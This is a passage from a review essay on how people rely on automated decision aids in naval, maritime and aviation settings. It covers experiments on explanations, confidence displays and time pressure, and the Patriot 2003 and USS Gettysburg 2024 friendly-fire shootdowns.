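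The group then tried telling people in advance what the aid, Caskade, took into account. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes the experiment, in which 72 psychology students each faced 40 encounters, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade gave each direction a penalty between 0 and 1 on separation, efficiency and the rules, and recommended the direction with the smaller total. For example, if a left turn scored 0.1 on separation, 0.2 on efficiency and 1 for breaking the rules (1.3 in total), and a right turn scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0 (1.5 in total), Caskade would recommend turning left. The students knew the three factors but not the arithmetic. They had eight seconds to act on the advice, which was wrong on 4 of the 32 turns.

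The students followed 82 per cent of correct advice to turn right but only 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left. When they ignored correct advice, the ships passed closer together, at an average of 32 pixels apart rather than 61. Overall, they followed 72 per cent of the correct advice and almost as much of the wrong advice, 68 per cent.

The group concluded that the explanation had raised compliance with recommendations to turn left. This is plausible, because a recommendation to break the rules looks like a mistake unless people know that the aid takes the rules into account, in which case they can infer that something else outweighed them. A tactical action officer would likewise want to know whether an aid that classifies an aircraft as hostile has taken the civil air lane into account. An officer who learns this beforehand doesn't have to spend time on it during the engagement.

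The evidence for the effect is weaker than the reasoning for it, because the paper gives two sets of figures for the 2020 results it uses as a baseline.

| Advice followed | 2020, one version | 2020, other version | Students told the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 63% | 48% | 61% |
| Turn right | 89% | Not given | 82% |
| All turns | 71% | 66% | 72% |

Compliance with advice to turn left rose by 13 points if the baseline was 48 per cent, but did not rise if it was 63 per cent. The two figures may come from the two experiments of 2020. A follow-up experiment, in which students also learned the factors beforehand, somewhat supports the claim. They followed about 70 per cent of advice to turn left, more than either baseline.

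Even a real rise would not show that the explanation caused it, because the group compared different samples of students and the aid had changed along with the instructions. Caskade applies a penalty for breaking the rules, so it recommends a left turn only when the case for it is strong. If the right turn in the example had scored 1.1 instead of 1.5, the new aid would have recommended it, whereas an aid that considered only separation would still have recommended turning left. Students may have accepted more left turns because the ones still recommended looked more sensible on the screen.

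The claim about performance has even weaker support. According to the abstract, compliance led to better performance, but according to the closing discussion, the ships passed no farther apart than in 2020. The improvement the paper does report is among students who rejected the advice, so greater compliance cannot explain it. These students kept average distances of 43 pixels for left turns and 24 for right turns, compared with 17 and 13.5 in the earlier study.

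### A confidence figure beside the advice

In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) showed half of their 56 students Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, as a percentage beside it during the task. The percentage made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice or how far apart the ships passed. With 28 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by about three to one.

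These confidence figures depended on the visible difficulty of each encounter, whereas the experimenters assigned the labels in the vehicle experiment at random. An encounter was hard when turning left would leave nearly the same distance between the ships as turning right. The experimenters made the aid err more often in hard encounters and lowered its confidence to match. The later paper gives the details.

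| Encounters with a turn | Confidence displayed | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The displayed confidence figures were in the right order but much too close together. A student who saw 78 per cent on one trial and 67 per cent on the next had little reason to treat the advice differently, although the first kind was always right and the second kind was wrong two times in five. Better-calibrated figures might have had more effect.

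The last column suggests another reason for the null result. Students followed the aid less as it became less reliable, whether or not they saw a confidence figure. They could see from the ships' positions which encounters were close calls, and feedback after each trial showed them where the aid went wrong, so they had already noticed what the figure showed. A confidence figure may be more useful when the operator cannot see the cause of the unreliability, as with a faulty sensor or an aircraft of a type that the program has rarely encountered.

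The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would rely on the aid more when the problem was hard. They attribute the result to lost trust and perhaps to overconfidence. But they measured trust only once, at the end, so they could not tell whether it fell during the hard trials. Rejecting advice that is right 59 per cent of the time may also not be a serious mistake, since the aid was only slightly better overall than an unaided person.

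Ignoring a good aid harms performance more. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found that people with a diagnostic aid fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Self-confidence probably explains part of this. In Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, which includes the hostile-ship task, people chose to use an aid more often the more their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves.

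### Why the reasons helped less than in vehicle planning

In vehicle planning, reasons helped students accept more of the good advice but not reject more of the bad. In the hostile-ship task, reasons didn't help participants do either. Patton and colleagues suspect the participants were too busy. Keeping track of six ships over a dozen moves takes a good deal of memory, and the sentence giving the reason was at the bottom of the screen, away from the ships.

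When the reason first appeared, participants paused for 2.3 seconds before their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. So they noticed it, but the extra 0.6 seconds is enough to read only two or three words of a fifteen-word sentence. Those who had learned the format may have needed to read only the count. The task had no deadline, so lack of time cannot be the explanation, though the effort of reading while remembering may be.

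A better explanation is that people could not use the reason to check the recommendation. In vehicle planning, the mistake behind a wrong recommendation was visible in the chart, such as a storm that was on the map but missing from the calculation. In the hostile-ship task, chance moves could make an innocent ship look hostile. The aid could then count the moves correctly, and so give an accurate reason, but still identify the wrong ship. The moves it counted were also no longer on the screen, and participants had been watching the same misleading movements.

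The aid's reason gave only the suspect's count, and it might have worked better if it had included the runner-up's. A count of 13 out of 15 is strong evidence if the next ship has 5, but weak if the next ship has 12. Seeing both counts would have helped participants judge when to keep moving. The TADMUS display similarly let officers open the rival hypothesis. Drawing the ships' past tracks on the map would have let participants check the count. *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* reports that such trails improved accuracy for people who had no aid. Reducing the number of ships from six to three also raised accuracy, from 47 to 58 per cent. None of these experiments combined the trails with the aid's advice.

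The rules of the road explain the collision results better than reading time or checking does. Students had a simple rule in mind and judged the advice by whether it agreed with that rule. The confidence figure could not help, because a student cannot learn from 67 per cent confidence in a left turn why the rule should give way. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies related to autonomous ships and proposes displays that trace a manoeuvre back to the collision rules. The Colorado group similarly suggests a simple comparison of how far apart the ships would pass after each turn. Either would let the operator see what breaking the rule gains, but the group has not yet tested its idea with Caskade.

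Practice may help more than either. In Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, participants judging ship movements first had to collect plenty of evidence and use a machine-learning aid. Once they were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less, but they still performed better than on trials without the aid.

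### Cognitive Shadow and the classification of vessels

A Canadian project is preparing to test recommendations and confidence figures in turn on a task closer to naval surveillance. Its software, Cognitive Shadow, learns how a person makes a certain kind of decision and offers advice based on that pattern. The developers have added a second model that predicts when that advice is likely to be wrong. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues have so far reported only the baseline (*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, 2026), in which 35 participants, nearly nine in ten of them students, worked without any aid.

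In each 12-minute scenario, participants classified 30 vessels by counting how many of seven warning signs each one showed, such as a switched-off identification transmitter. Vessels with up to two signs were friendly, those with three or four were uncertain, and those with five or more were suspect. The signs changed twice during the scenario, so participants had to check the vessels again.

Participants were right about 81 per cent of the time, and when they were wrong they usually chose the less threatening category. They recognised 96 to 98 per cent of the friendly vessels but only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ones. Schulze and colleagues describe this as a conservative strategy that avoids false alarms. On a warship, underestimating a threat would be the less cautious error, closer to the *Stark*'s than to the *Vincennes*'s. Some of the errors may instead have come from participants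 failing to check vessels again, which would produce the same pattern if vessels became suspect more often than they stopped being suspect.

Schulze and colleagues also intend to use the baseline data to train Cognitive Shadow. Software that imitates a person's decisions can be more consistent than the person, but it will copy any systematic bias. If it learns from people who label suspect vessels "uncertain", it may recommend "uncertain" to an operator who already tends to choose that label, and the operator may take the agreement as confirmation. The second model might detect the problem if it learns from the true categories. The next phases will add the recommendations and then the confidence values, so the experiment should be able to separate their effects.

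### What mariners expect from an assistant

Few of the participants in these experiments had ever stood a watch. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had. Belgian defence research money paid for the survey, but it went to students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy, so it covers merchant mariners and not naval officers. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 finished, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

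Respondents looked at still pictures of two collision situations, one clear and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the same pictures with a simulated assistant's recommendation, which was always correct, and scores for how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. Their trust was moderate, almost the same in both situations, and did not differ significantly with age or experience at sea.

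Most respondents disagreed that they had changed their intention after seeing the assistant. Their own answers had generally been correct already, so they had little to change, and the result does not necessarily mean that they ignored the assistant. The survey cannot show what they would do when the assistant is right and they are wrong.

The written comments are more informative. Respondents liked the prospect of saving time and reassuring young officers. They worried about faulty sensors, false GPS signals and more alarms on the bridge, but most of all that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. There was a small sign of the same problem in the hostile-ship experiment. In the two trials after the aid was removed, participants did significantly worse than before they had used it. Two trials after half an hour's help are poor evidence about the effects of years of use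 at sea, but the participants had not learned the task by watching the aid.

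## Explanations of machine-learning advice when time is short

The simulated assistant in the Antwerp survey gave mariners scores for how much speed and rudder had each contributed to its recommendation. Developers often explain machine-learning models this way. The scores resemble the lists of evidence on the TADMUS display, but they only approximate how the model reached its answer, so they are harder to check in a hurry.

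### Why the explanation is an approximation

Calfee and Rowe's simulated officer adds up points for each aircraft. A display of those points would show the whole calculation, so an officer who disagreed could find the line at fault. A machine-learning model may combine its inputs using millions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. No list short enough to read can reproduce the result, so developers attach a simplified account of the calculation.

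Feature highlights mark the inputs that most affected the answer, such as an aircraft's altitude or particular words in a message. Similar past cases are examples from the training data that resemble the current case or influenced the answer. Generated text is an argument written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.

The readings highlighted in an explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its result. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested their highlights by deletion. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a 90 per cent probability of attack and the explanation highlights three readings. The tester replaces those three with other values from the training data and runs the model again. If the probability falls to 40 per cent, the readings mattered, but if it falls only to 88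 per cent, the highlights were misleading.

Passing this test shows only that the highlights match what the model used. If a model has wrongly learned that every low aircraft near a coast is an attacker, an accurate explanation will highlight low altitude, and the officer will see a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

Generated text can also be convincing whether or not the advice is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain its predictions in neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive styles, changing only the last instruction of the request. The language became measurably more persuasive, but the predictions and their accuracy stayed almost the same.

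### Experiments from 2019 to 2022

One early worry was that people would ignore good advice. The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an online game by James Schaffer and colleagues, in which players chose each round whether to cooperate with the others or act against them. A program offered advice, but players had to call it up themselves. The advice was always right in some versions and contained errors in others, and some versions also gave reasons for it.

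Players went against the advice in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it contained. Those who thought they knew the game well used the advice least and scored worse than players who claimed to know less. When the screen showed reasons for the advice, these confident players followed it no more often and were less aware of what was happening in the game. The weakest players were the most likely to report that they trusted the AI, although they neglected its advice.

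If the game offered two moves, players choosing at random would have disagreed with the advice only half the time, so they must have favoured the move that was not advised, perhaps because the best move felt wrong to them. The result may therefore depend as much on the game as on distrust of machines. People in the later experiments followed advice far more often.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the opposite problem with 1,626 people. In earlier studies the AI was usually so much better than the participants that they would have done best to accept all its advice. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent. Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered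 logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone with an AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

People working with an AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence figure brought no significant further gain. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. To prevent this, one version of the display also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent, much as the TADMUS display let officers open the rival hypothesis. The low-confidence half of each set of reviews contained seven of the AI's eight errors, so the extra evidence appeared for most of them, but accuracy still did not improve significantly.

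In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface to make people think before they accept advice. The interface may require them to give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. In a task with pictures of food, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations alone did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

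The participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that forcing also led them to reject correct advice more often. The effect may therefore have come partly from general suspicion, like that of operator B in the signal detection example.

A person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice or simply accept it. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people choose by weighing the effort each option takes against its chance of being right, often without noticing. In their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if reading it and checking the advice takes much less effort than doing the task alone. Otherwise, people will go on accepting advice as before.

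Five experiments with 731 people tested this account. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In small mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In larger mazes, which take longer to solve alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance. It fell further when explanations were easier to check, such as highlighting on the maze instead of written text. It also fell when correct answers paid more.

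A maze suits this theory unusually well because people can check whether a marked route reaches the exit or runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a review don't allow such a check, which may be why Bansal and colleagues found no gain. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) doubt that real decisions often meet the conditions under which explanations helped.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

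Researchers now often score reliance with two measures, both used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once. Participants answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the participant switches to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the participant keeps the first answer.

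In an invented example, an officer judges 20 alerts as real or false, and the advice is right on 14.

| First answer | Advice | Alerts | What the officer does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | Keeps the answer | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Switches on 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps the answer on 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 3/6, or 0.50, and relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 0.25. The officer was right on 12 alerts both before and after seeing the advice, because the advice corrected three mistakes and caused three others. An evaluator who measured only agreement would find that the officer's final answers matched the advice on 16 of the 20 alerts, which looks like successful teamwork.

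These measures leave out the eight alerts on which the officer and the advice were both right from the start. The West Point experiment apparently coded such cases as algorithm aversion. However, the measures use few cases, and an aid that is nearly always right leaves hardly any for calculating relative self-reliance.

### Chat and dashboard explanations for drone alerts

Nguyen and colleagues used both measures in an experiment on software that detects cyber-attacks on drones. Their 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning. Each audited the same 20 alerts, of which the software got 14 right and 6 wrong. The experimenters chose alerts for which the software's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Participants recorded a decision before and after using the interface.

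A third of the participants saw only the software's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with four tools, which showed which readings had contributed to the verdict, how each reading generally affected it, the smallest change that would have altered it, and what happened if the participant changed a value. The last third could get the same evidence by asking a language model, which answered in sentences.

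| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, unlike those in Bansal's experiment. But someone who accepted every verdict from the software would have scored 0.70, so most of the gain could have come from people agreeing more often with software that was usually right. When the software was wrong, participants who used the chat abandoned about nine in ten of their correct answers, even though they had recorded those answers before seeing the software's verdict. They also rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard.

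The evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard is weak. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences across all three groups together, and the verdict-only group accounts for much of the difference. I calculate roughly that the gap between 0.29 and 0.11, in two groups of 19 with scores this scattered, could easily be due to chance. Their test statistics for reliance also look several times too large for 57 people, as though the analysis had counted each person more than once. If this were corrected, the fall in self-reliance from 0.57 would probably remain statistically significant, but the rise in relative AI reliance might not.

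Marusich, of the Army's research laboratory, and colleagues give firmer evidence that generated text raises reliance. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with one of the three styles of text.

The style of the text made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often when the text was neutral, and in an exploratory analysis much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. This confirms Bansal's finding for a newer kind of explanation. The extremely persuasive text did not significantly increase reliance, perhaps because its exaggeration put people off, but it made them take much longer to decide.

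The measured delay left out the time the text took to appear word by word, because the clock started only when the text was complete. An officer would lose that time as well. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar, but did not test the newer explanations on people.

### Experiments with a time limit

Nguyen's participants audited alerts after the event, and Marusich's had no deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) gave participants a deadline. They prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave an intermediate symptom as the reason, and participants could check that reason against the rules. It recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of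 the time, a valid but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a clock that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien.

| | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, no clock | Seconds, clock | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock |
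|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown at once | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Time pressure harmed the performance of people without an AI most. With the AI, participants worked much faster and lost little accuracy, but those who saw the advice immediately followed bad advice much more often. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice kept over-reliance lower but added 14 seconds to each decision. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in accuracy.

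The over-reliance figure of 0.59 exaggerates the harm because it includes accepting valid but inferior medicines, which earned half marks. An officer who accepts a second-best plan for sending a helicopter makes a similar minor mistake. Accepting a wrong identity for an airliner is much more serious, and the experiment had no error of that kind.

Time pressure can also affect how people work after it ends. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without time pressure. Those who had worked under pressure kept working quickly once it was removed, and the pressure made no significant difference to over-reliance. Crews who train only in fast scenarios might likewise keep working quickly on quieter watches.

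Participants who over-relied on the advice in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second. On hard questions under time pressure, the half who over-relied most scored about 55 per cent when they saw the advice immediately and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half gained nothing from answering first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests requiring a first answer only from people who tend to over-rely.

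In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancer cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

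The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger and moved the experts' answers closer to the AI's. More experienced and more confident experts relied on the AI less. The 7 per cent is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts followed wrong advice when they received it. However, cancer cells are hard to count by eye, and some experts would have changed their answers over two weeks without any advice.

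Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao in which people answered before seeing the advice, and usually relied on it less when they were given less time to reconsider. In a study by Rastogi, people who had more time were better able to move away from the AI's answer.

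Much of this makes sense if people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have, whether it came from the advice or from their own judgment. Answering before they see the advice could therefore strengthen a mistaken first guess, and the officers in Liebhaber and Feher's study already held on to such guesses. Answering first would help a captain who tends to accept the software's label, but it might have done nothing for the tactical information coordinator on the *Vincennes*, who was already sure of an attack.

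### Pilots who had to divert

Zhang and colleagues gave experts a more realistic task. In a flight simulator, 32 airline pilots chose where to land after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination airport. Eight pilots received recommended airports. Eight saw only hints throughout the flight, such as a red mark beside a wet runway. Eight had both, and eight had the same information with no AI support. The software used a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a learned model, but the formula had so many criteria that a pilot could not easily see why it preferred an airport.

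After Hamburg closed, the software recommended Hanover without accounting for the other flights that would divert there. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI, four with hints and three with both hints and recommendations. The groups were small, and pilots who asked learned that their airline would accept Hanover. But the decision was not urgent, so the pilots who followed the recommendation had time to question it.

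Several pilots also found the red mark for Berlin's slightly wet runway hard to ignore, even though they considered the wetness harmless. A highlight on a tactical display might likewise make an unimportant fact look like evidence.

Recommendations did not always save time. In the medical emergency, the most urgent of the three scenarios, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those without AI, apparently because they had to check the recommendation. Pilots who also had hints beforehand decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Many of them had already chosen an airport in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

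### Thirty seconds to check a threat

Suppose an aid classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and the tactical action officer has 30 seconds to decide. At 450 knots, the aircraft covers nearly four nautical miles in that time. If giving the order takes 10 seconds, 20 remain for checking the classification. As a rough assumption, looking up one fact takes three seconds, comparing one past case takes five, and reading a word takes a quarter of a second.

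| What the officer sees | What checking involves | Time | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Looking up the six most important kinds of evidence | 18 s, before weighing them | Any mistake visible in the sensor data |
| Three highlighted features | Looking up each value | 9 s | A wrong value, but not a wrong weight |
| Three similar past attacks | Comparing each with the present track | 15 s | Little, unless past airliners also appear |
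| A 60-word paragraph making three claims | Reading it and looking up each claim | 24 s | A false claim, but too late |
| "Descending", beside a plot of measured height | One look at the plot | 3 s | An aircraft that is really climbing |

On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, the explanatory paragraph is useless here because checking it takes longer than looking at the evidence directly. The officer would have to accept it or ignore it. The past cases save little time. Higher stakes make people more willing to check, but don't give them more time to do so.

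Only a single claim shown beside its measurement is as easy to check as a marked route through a maze. On the *Vincennes*, it would have exposed a false report that the aircraft was descending. But this check can only disprove a reason for the classification, not confirm the classification itself. A real descent does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since airliners descend too, and an IFF reply attached to the wrong aircraft would look correct on the plot. The officer also needs to see the strongest fact against the classification, such as a position inside a civil airway, which would take another three seconds to check.

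Longer explanations are more useful early in an encounter. The aircraft in the first section's example took eight minutes to arrive, so an officer could compare past cases or question a doubtful highlight in the second or third minute. That would follow the pattern of the pilots who had hints during normal flight, although nobody has tested it with a naval crew. A missile that first appears 90 seconds away leaves no time for this, so officers can examine the software's reasons only when they set the conditions for automatic fire.

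## Two friendly-fire cases: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

American air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft that they took for enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003 and over the Red Sea in 2024, and inquiries have examined what their equipment showed them. In Iraq, the software of the Army's Patriot missile system wrongly classified two aircraft, and the crews fired. In the Red Sea, the displays on the cruiser USS Gettysburg lacked the signals that would have identified two returning jets as friendly, and the crew themselves assigned the wrong identity.

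### Patriot crews in Iraq

The Patriot is a land-based system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where soldiers watch tracks much as a ship's crew does. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

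Patriot crews could choose how much the software did. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 report, set Patriot's modes beside those of Aegis.

| What the software does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the crew | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Assigns identities | Preset rules, which can also query IFF and remove suspected clutter | Automatic identification mode |
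| Picks out threats, but a person must fire | Auto SM | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. In this mode, according to Cummings and colleagues, operators had about 15 seconds to reject an engagement. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and would not have fired unless the operator acted. In those cases, a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft.

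A wrong classification can also make operators think they have less time to check it. Suppose an aircraft is misclassified as a ballistic missile when it is 25 nautical miles from the point by which the battery must fire. A ballistic missile at 3,000 knots would cover that distance in 30 seconds, but an aircraft at 450 knots takes 200 seconds. An operator who believes the label will think only 30 seconds remain, so firing without a check will seem justified.

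In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It attributed the shootdowns to human and mechanical weaknesses that lined up across several layers of protection, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. The Board criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software as badly suited to the mission.

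Army air-defence training was another weakness. Critics objected that it consisted of rote drills that gave operators little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine, training and that reputation together taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. They quote one researcher's view that the operators were only nominally in control, and another's that a semiautomatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

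Accepting every classification does little harm if most of the tracks the system labels as missiles really are missiles. It is much more dangerous when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, even if the software is equally good at telling the two apart. The habits Patriot crews had learned may therefore have suited the war they had prepared for better than the one they fought.

### Similar software under two doctrines

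Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias. In their account, the Army's choices favoured decisions by the machine, while the Navy's favoured decisions by people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors share the job of identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the software is in an automatic mode. They also learn in training that parts of the system are likely to fail, and the training makes the watch team responsible for the result.

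This explanation of the difference is reasonable, but two cases are not enough to separate it from other causes. The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as its doctrine, and the Army and the Navy defend different things with crews of different sizes. Kahn and colleagues' Navy example, the 1988 airliner shootdown, also depends on their mistaken claim about what Aegis had identified.

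A 1991 training manual is evidence of the Navy's attitude. It tells officers that their IFF equipment may well be faulty and that they should send aircraft to look at any contact that does not reply. This scepticism is healthy, but the same passage adds that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Officers who follow the manual will therefore rely on equipment they know may be faulty when they have no time to check the contact.

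In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg had a failing IFF system and unidentified contacts close to an aircraft carrier. Its crew believed they had almost no time to respond.

### The night of 21 December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December. It did not take part in planning the carrier's first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, traces much of what followed to the cruiser's separation from the group.

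The sequence below comes mainly from Air Force Times' account of the investigation. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time, though it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | The cruiser's IFF and its Link 16 data link fail repeatedly |
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches its strikes on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
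| Evening | Houthi drones and missiles arrive sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike aircraft to defend the ships |
| As the jets return | The watch changes in the cruiser's combat information centre, and the ship reduces its radar coverage so that its helicopter can land |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The cruiser fires one missile at each of two F/A-18s and tracks a third without firing |
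| Until about 23:30 | The officer on watch for the group's admiral gives no order to cease fire |

The first missile destroyed a jet that was on its way to land after refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members ejected when they saw the missile turn towards them, and rescuers picked them up. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile heading for their aircraft. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind and fell into the sea.

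Accounts differ on why the missile missed. The aircrew reported seeing its rocket motor burn out, while AP (2025) writes that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. If AP is right, someone aboard recognised the mistake within about a minute.

### What the cruiser's screens showed

The two jets appeared on the *Gettysburg*'s screens as "unknown", and the team in its combat information centre believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The belief had some basis, because the group had been shooting at drones and missiles for hours. People aboard the cruiser also thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, which would have made anything still flying towards the carrier suspicious.

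Two automatic systems should have corrected them: IFF, and Link 16, over which an aircraft regularly transmits its own position and identity. Both had faults. Watchstanders told investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed out-of-date replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted military mode), or failed to match replies with the data that ships share from their radars. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the team that came on watch while the jets were returning did not know about the IFF fault.

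The cruiser's crew also had fewer ways than usual to identify the tracks. The ship's radar coverage had returned to normal only shortly before it fired, so the watch team may have had little history for either track. The Hawkeye aircraft overhead, which normally gives the group a second radar picture from high altitude, was having radar trouble.

Even so, investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that people failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a colleague or superior until the person responds. At 23:25 the admiral's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had been treating as a cruise missile, so a screen elsewhere in the group correctly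 showed the aircraft as friendly. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

The cruiser's team either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Investigators found that the admiral should have prevented the second shot, but a minute or less left very little time for a warning to get from one ship's staff to another ship's captain. Asking earlier whether all the jets had landed would have been more likely to work.

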